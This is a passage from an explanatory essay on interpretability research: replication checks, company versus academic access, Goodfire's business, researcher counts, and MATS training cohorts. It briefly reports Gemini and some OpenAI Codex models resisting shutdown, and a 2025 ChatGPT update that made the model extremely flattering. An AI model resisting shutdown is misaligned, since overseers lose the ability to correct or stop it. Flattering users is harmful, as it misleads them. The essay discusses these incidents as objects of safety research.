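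AI agents now do some of this checking. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated evaluator that reruns the experiments in interpretability projects, including projects by other agents. Many of the experiments would not run, often because of missing software or activations of the wrong shape. In one study of how a model completes acronyms, the evaluator found a circuit that overlapped with the original, but the main score came out at 0.72 instead of 0.66. The same discrepancy appeared in all three reruns, which suggests a fault in the original evaluation rather than chance.

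*Mechanist* (2026) introduces a system for a harder kind of replication. Its developers gave it and two other AI systems the central claims of 16 recent papers but not the papers or their code, so each system had to design its own experiments. This tests whether a claim depends on the original method. If a replication fails, someone still has to find out whether the claim was wrong or the system made a mistake.

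### Cheap checks

Some checks are quick enough for a fast-moving project. A random-network control needs no retraining, and sometimes researchers can simply rotate one layer's activations at random or shuffle the labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, so a team could wait to add the control until it wants to claim a result. Research judged by practical tasks needs such controls too, because a benchmark score can look good by chance.

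Researchers can also write down a prediction before running the experiment, as OpenAI's team did with its bracket-counting circuit. An explanation fitted to existing results is less likely to pass such a test.

Held-out tests are most useful when they include cases where rival explanations lead to different predictions, such as the sentences about two people of the same sex that revealed Drori's misleading pronoun circuits.

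## Who should do the work: companies, universities and the safety talent pool

A doctoral student can run a random-network control or a held-out test on any model whose developer has published the weights, but running the same test on the newest Claude or Gemini usually requires a job at the company that trained it. Much of what each group of researchers can study therefore depends on which models they can access.

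### What only a company can see

Anthropic's steering tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 required the activations of a then-unreleased model and a comparison with an earlier version of it. Google DeepMind's search for odd behaviour in training transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro also depended on private data. Its researchers find such transcripts especially interesting because any behaviour that reinforcement learning strengthened probably occurred in some of them. Someone who has only the finished weights may find the same behaviour but can't look up how the model learned it.

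Large companies cannot study the internals of one another's closed models. Gemini stopped resisting shutdown once the instructions were clear, but the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally still resisted. DeepMind's team could not investigate why because those models are closed. A footnote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* offers only a guess, that models specialised for coding may treat the shutdown script as another puzzle to solve.

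Companies also know what it takes to use a safety method in a product. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what AI safety organisations need, and concluded that nobody outside the leading companies can study the work of putting safety research into production. Engineers who do this work have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. A university group can show that a deception probe works on an open model, but not that a company could run it on every customer query.

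Such access can matter more than team size. Lindsey's group had five members when DeepMind's team praised it for its discoveries in new models.

### What outsiders can do

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to estimate that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. That is short compared with a doctorate, so outside researchers can study most new abilities soon after they appear, though too late to influence a company's decision to release its own model. An open model with similar benchmark scores also may not misbehave in the same way as a closed one, because its developers trained it differently.

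Shared tools lower the cost of interpretability research outside companies. With Gemma Scope 2, outside researchers don't have to pay to train their own SAEs for the Gemma models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an academic project based at Northeastern University, runs large open models on shared hardware and lets researchers read and change the activations remotely.

Nanda told Wiblin that interpretability needs unusually little computing power, because researchers rarely have to train a language model themselves and can reuse an expensive tool many times. The autumn 2026 fellowship from MATS (2026) includes $8,000 a month for computing over ten weeks, or about $18,000 in total. A fellow could afford the reinforcement learning for a natural language autoencoder on a 27-billion-parameter model, which took 16 chips a day and a half, or about $1,700 at an illustrative $3 per chip-hour.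 But OpenAI's weight-sparse models take far more compute to train than ordinary models of similar ability. Lack of compute therefore mostly keeps outsiders from training new kinds of model, and much less from studying finished ones.

DeepMind's team believes its pragmatic approach applies just as well outside the AI companies. The team says it largely left its own advantages out of its advice, and that simple methods, which need less compute and engineering, may suit outsiders even better. The shutdown study supports this. Nanda told Wiblin that anyone could do similar research by reading the chain of thought of an open reasoning model.

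The advice about what to explore is harder for outsiders to follow. The team recommends studying real examples of worrying behaviour in recent models, and points out that the first people to examine a new phenomenon have the easiest discoveries to make. Those people usually work at the company that trained the model. Outsiders often have to rely on model organisms, which the team holds to a higher standard. They can reduce this disadvantage by sharing their model organisms. One group, for example, released models trained to keep secrets so that others could practise extracting the secrets. Outsiders can much more easily follow the team's advice on method, which is to try simple techniques first and check the result on a task.

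### What universities are for

Anthropic's interpretability team now favours research that could help within 18 months. If other companies do the same, universities and nonprofits such as ARC will do most of the slower work. Academics already do some of it, including most of the work on causal abstraction, the mathematical theory of what makes an explanation faithful. Universities are also a natural place to work with other sciences, though companies can do this too. Anthropic, for example, asked neuroscientists to comment on its workspace study.

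Independence matters most for audits. A company that inspects its own model before release has a financial interest in the result and decides what to publish. Academics have no such stake in a particular product, but they can seldom examine the model itself. They can still test the company's methods on open models, as AxBench, from a Stanford-based team, did with SAEs. Companies can also criticize their own work, as DeepMind did when it published its own negative results on SAEs two months later. Academics are not always financially independent, either. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists Google DeepMind and Goodfire among the funders of work on causal abstraction.

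An outside auditor with temporary access to an unreleased model would have both advantages. Without such access, companies will do most of the work on unreleased models and recent incidents, while outsiders are better placed to work on theory and to check whether a method works on more than one company's models.

### Interpretability as a business

Goodfire's business depends on finding uses for interpretability that customers will pay for. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire argues that AI developers lack tools that programmers take for granted, such as an error report that points to the faulty line. Its main example is the 2025 update that made ChatGPT extremely flattering. Before the release, OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour felt "off". Goodfire thinks better debugging tools might have let OpenAI trace this impression to a specific change in the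 model.

Flattery was a fault customers could see and OpenAI wanted to fix. A business has good reason to work on faults like this, and less reason to search for deception that no customer has noticed. A tool that compares a model before and after training could help with both. But a company that measures its tools by how well they fix known faults may not learn how often they miss hidden ones.

Goodfire also studies scientific models. It found that the activations of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences built by the Arc Institute, encode where a species belongs on the tree of life. Biologists already have good evidence about that tree, so Goodfire could check its result against it. Researchers who look for a concept in a language model rarely have comparable evidence. Goodfire also hopes to learn new biology from such models, and in September 2025 it announced a collaboration on genomic medicine.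 The main benefit for safety is a stricter test of interpretability methods, but researchers cannot study scheming or evaluation awareness in a model of DNA.

Despite its commercial aims, Goodfire does basic research that has no obvious customer yet, such as parameter decomposition and Cammarata's work on neurons. Goodfire has an interest in presenting the field as young, promising and short of money, so its optimism deserves some caution. Its technical claims are easier to judge because outsiders can test them on open models, as inneratom-ai did with Goodfire's results on neurons.

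### Counting the researchers

In a December 2025 review, Arb Research estimated how many full-time researchers work in each area of technical AI safety. Its reviewers were not specialists in most areas, spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information.

| Area | Full-time researchers | Papers and posts listed for 2025 | Funders named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 33 | None |
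| Sparse coding, including SAEs | 50–100 | 44 | AI companies, Long-Term Future Fund, Coefficient Giving |
| Monitoring concepts in activations | 50–100 | 11 | Coefficient Giving, Anthropic, academic groups |
| Activation engineering, including steering | 20–100 | 15 | Coefficient Giving, Anthropic |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 3 | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, academic groups |
| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 | 11 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, UK AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving |
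| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 10–100 | 17 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
| AI control | 5–50 | 22 | None |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large grantmaker. The review gives few funding amounts. For example, it reports more than $1 million for research on emergent misalignment but no total for any kind of interpretability, so the table shows who funds the work but not which area gets the most money.

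The review's interpretability categories, including several smaller ones that the table omits, add up to roughly 380 to 930 people, far more than Goodfire's guess of fewer than 150 full-time researchers or the "couple of hundred" that Nanda mentioned to Wiblin. Much of the difference probably comes from counting people more than once. Nanda's name, for instance, appears in five categories.

Arb Research's review is good evidence that interpretability is a large part of AI safety research, but it doesn't reliably show how interpretability researchers divide between the ambitious and pragmatic camps. The table lists about three times as many researchers under reverse engineering as under pragmatic interpretability, which seems to support DeepMind's suspicion that too many people do reverse engineering. But Arb Research put a paper on auditing agents under reverse engineering and DeepMind's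 concept ablation project under activation engineering, and both fit the pragmatic approach. The entry for pragmatic interpretability also has the same estimate and the same ten names as a catch-all entry for "other" interpretability, and the ten include the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive.

### A training programme changes its mix

MATS has trained many of the field's newcomers, so its cohorts show which research areas newcomers have been choosing. According to MATS, about a fifth of final projects in summer 2023 involved mechanistic interpretability. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that interpretability featured in 52% of presentations that winter. The winter figure uses a broader category, so the real increase may have been smaller.

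The MATS organisers decided that this was too much interpretability. They wanted a varied set of research bets, so each mentor's value depended on what the others were working on. They also worried about their own influence, because a cohort of about 60 was large compared with the roughly 500 technical researchers they thought worked in AI safety. By winter 2025, MATS had deliberately reduced the share of interpretability among its 80 or so fellows and given more places to evaluations, oversight and control.

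Demand for places at MATS has grown quickly. In winter 2023–24, the programme accepted 15% of 429 applicants. For summer 2026, *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers, or 5.7%. Applicants for empirical research, which includes much of interpretability, received 107 of those offers. MATS could easily fill more places, so what it chooses to offer affects the field more than what applicants prefer.

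### The argument that interpretability attracts too many people

Nanda, who has probably trained as many interpretability researchers as anyone, told Wiblin that the field is likely to be oversubscribed compared with other kinds of AI safety research. He called it "a bit of a nerd snipe", meaning technically minded people find its puzzles hard to resist. It also has better teaching materials than newer areas such as AI control and model organisms. He worried that too few people seemed excited about making AI systems safe in the first place, for example through scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check themselves.

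Interpretability is also easy to enter. Nanda says newcomers need to be fluent in linear algebra and know some probability and calculus, but don't need a mathematics degree. He writes in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* that five of his eight scholars in an earlier MATS cohort started with little experience of mechanistic interpretability and still did very well. These scholars were highly selected, so most beginners should expect slower progress.

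None of this implies that interpretability is less valuable than other research. The argument is about what one more person would add. As an illustration, suppose that the value of a field grows with the square root of the number of people *n* in it, because the first arrivals take the best projects:

$$V(n) = k\sqrt{n}, \qquad \text{average} = \frac{k}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{one more person} \approx \frac{k}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

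A newcomer then adds half as much as the average member. If the average interpretability researcher produces 3 units of value, the next one adds 1.5. Suppose the average control researcher produces only 2 units, but the field is still so small that a newcomer also adds 2. Someone equally good at both should choose control, even though the average interpretability researcher produces more.

Nobody has measured these quantities, and the square root is an assumption. Goodfire points out that other areas of AI, such as computer vision, advanced rapidly once they grew. If interpretability is still small enough for researchers to speed up one another's work, a newcomer could add more than the average researcher does. But DeepMind's team thinks the next researcher in ambitious reverse engineering would probably achieve more by changing approach.

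### Replies

The most common reply is that the total numbers are tiny. Even on the highest estimates, fewer than a thousand people work on interpretability, and at each of the five large AI companies that Arb compared, safety teams made up less than 5% of the staff. Nanda agrees that far more AI researchers should work on safety, including interpretability. But this is a reason to bring people into AI safety from elsewhere, and it doesn't help someone already in the field choose an area.

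The two decisions are linked if interpretability attracts people who would otherwise not work on safety. Rocket and colleagues asked the winter 2023–24 MATS scholars what they would have done without the program. About 24% would have done alignment research on their own without a mentor, and 21% would have worked for a technology company on something else. Someone in the second group who didn't work on interpretability might take a job unrelated to safety. The survey covered every research area, so we can't tell from it how many interpretability researchers are in that position.

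Nanda himself qualifies this argument, mainly because he thinks people are less interchangeable than it assumes. He thinks he would be much less effective in another field, because he enjoys the quick feedback in interpretability and finds its problems beautiful. In the example above, anyone more than a third better at interpretability than at control should choose interpretability, since 1.5 × 4/3 = 2. Nanda advises people with no strong preference to pick a more neglected area.

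An analysis of applications to MATS gives some evidence that the areas suit different people. Mentors in empirical interpretability weighted mathematics and research skills heavily, while those in control and oversight preferred software engineering and soft skills. These preferences may differ from what makes people succeed. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in, but had almost no relationship with how mentors later rated the work of those admitted. Most of those admitted probably had good scores, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

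DeepMind's team thinks interpretability skills transfer well. A researcher who has learned to rule out other explanations when swapping activations can do the same when editing a prompt, as the team did in its shutdown study. If so, training in interpretability remains useful to someone who later moves to auditing or control. But transferable skills also make it easier to leave a crowded area, which weakens the claim that interpretability researchers would be much less useful elsewhere.

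The label also covers much more than it used to, as DeepMind's broad definition shows. In December 2025, its researchers described the interpretability of reasoning models as extremely neglected, and thought it much easier to make a large contribution there than on SAEs. Researchers can therefore leave a crowded topic without leaving the field, and the number of "interpretability researchers" is a poor guide to whether a particular project is neglected.

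### The shortage of supervisors

The MATS interviews suggest that AI safety organisations have plenty of promising juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. Organisations respond by hiring people who can already work independently, even when they have money for more staff. In MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, 95% of mentors said that taking on another scholar would have slowed their own projects. The value of one more newcomer is therefore what the newcomer achieves minus the work the supervisor gives up, at least until the newcomer can supervise others.

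AI tools may change this calculation. Nanda told Wiblin in 2025 that his latest group of scholars was notably more productive than earlier ones, and guessed that language models were the main reason. He thought the models helped beginners more than experts, because they are good at explaining things. The organisations MATS interviewed saw a different pattern in engineering, where senior staff noticed badly designed AI-written code and juniors often accepted it. These organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people who can choose a research direction and judge AI output. Those skills may be harder to teach in short training programmes. Several organisations told MATS that a three-month project is often too short to show whether someone can do research independently.
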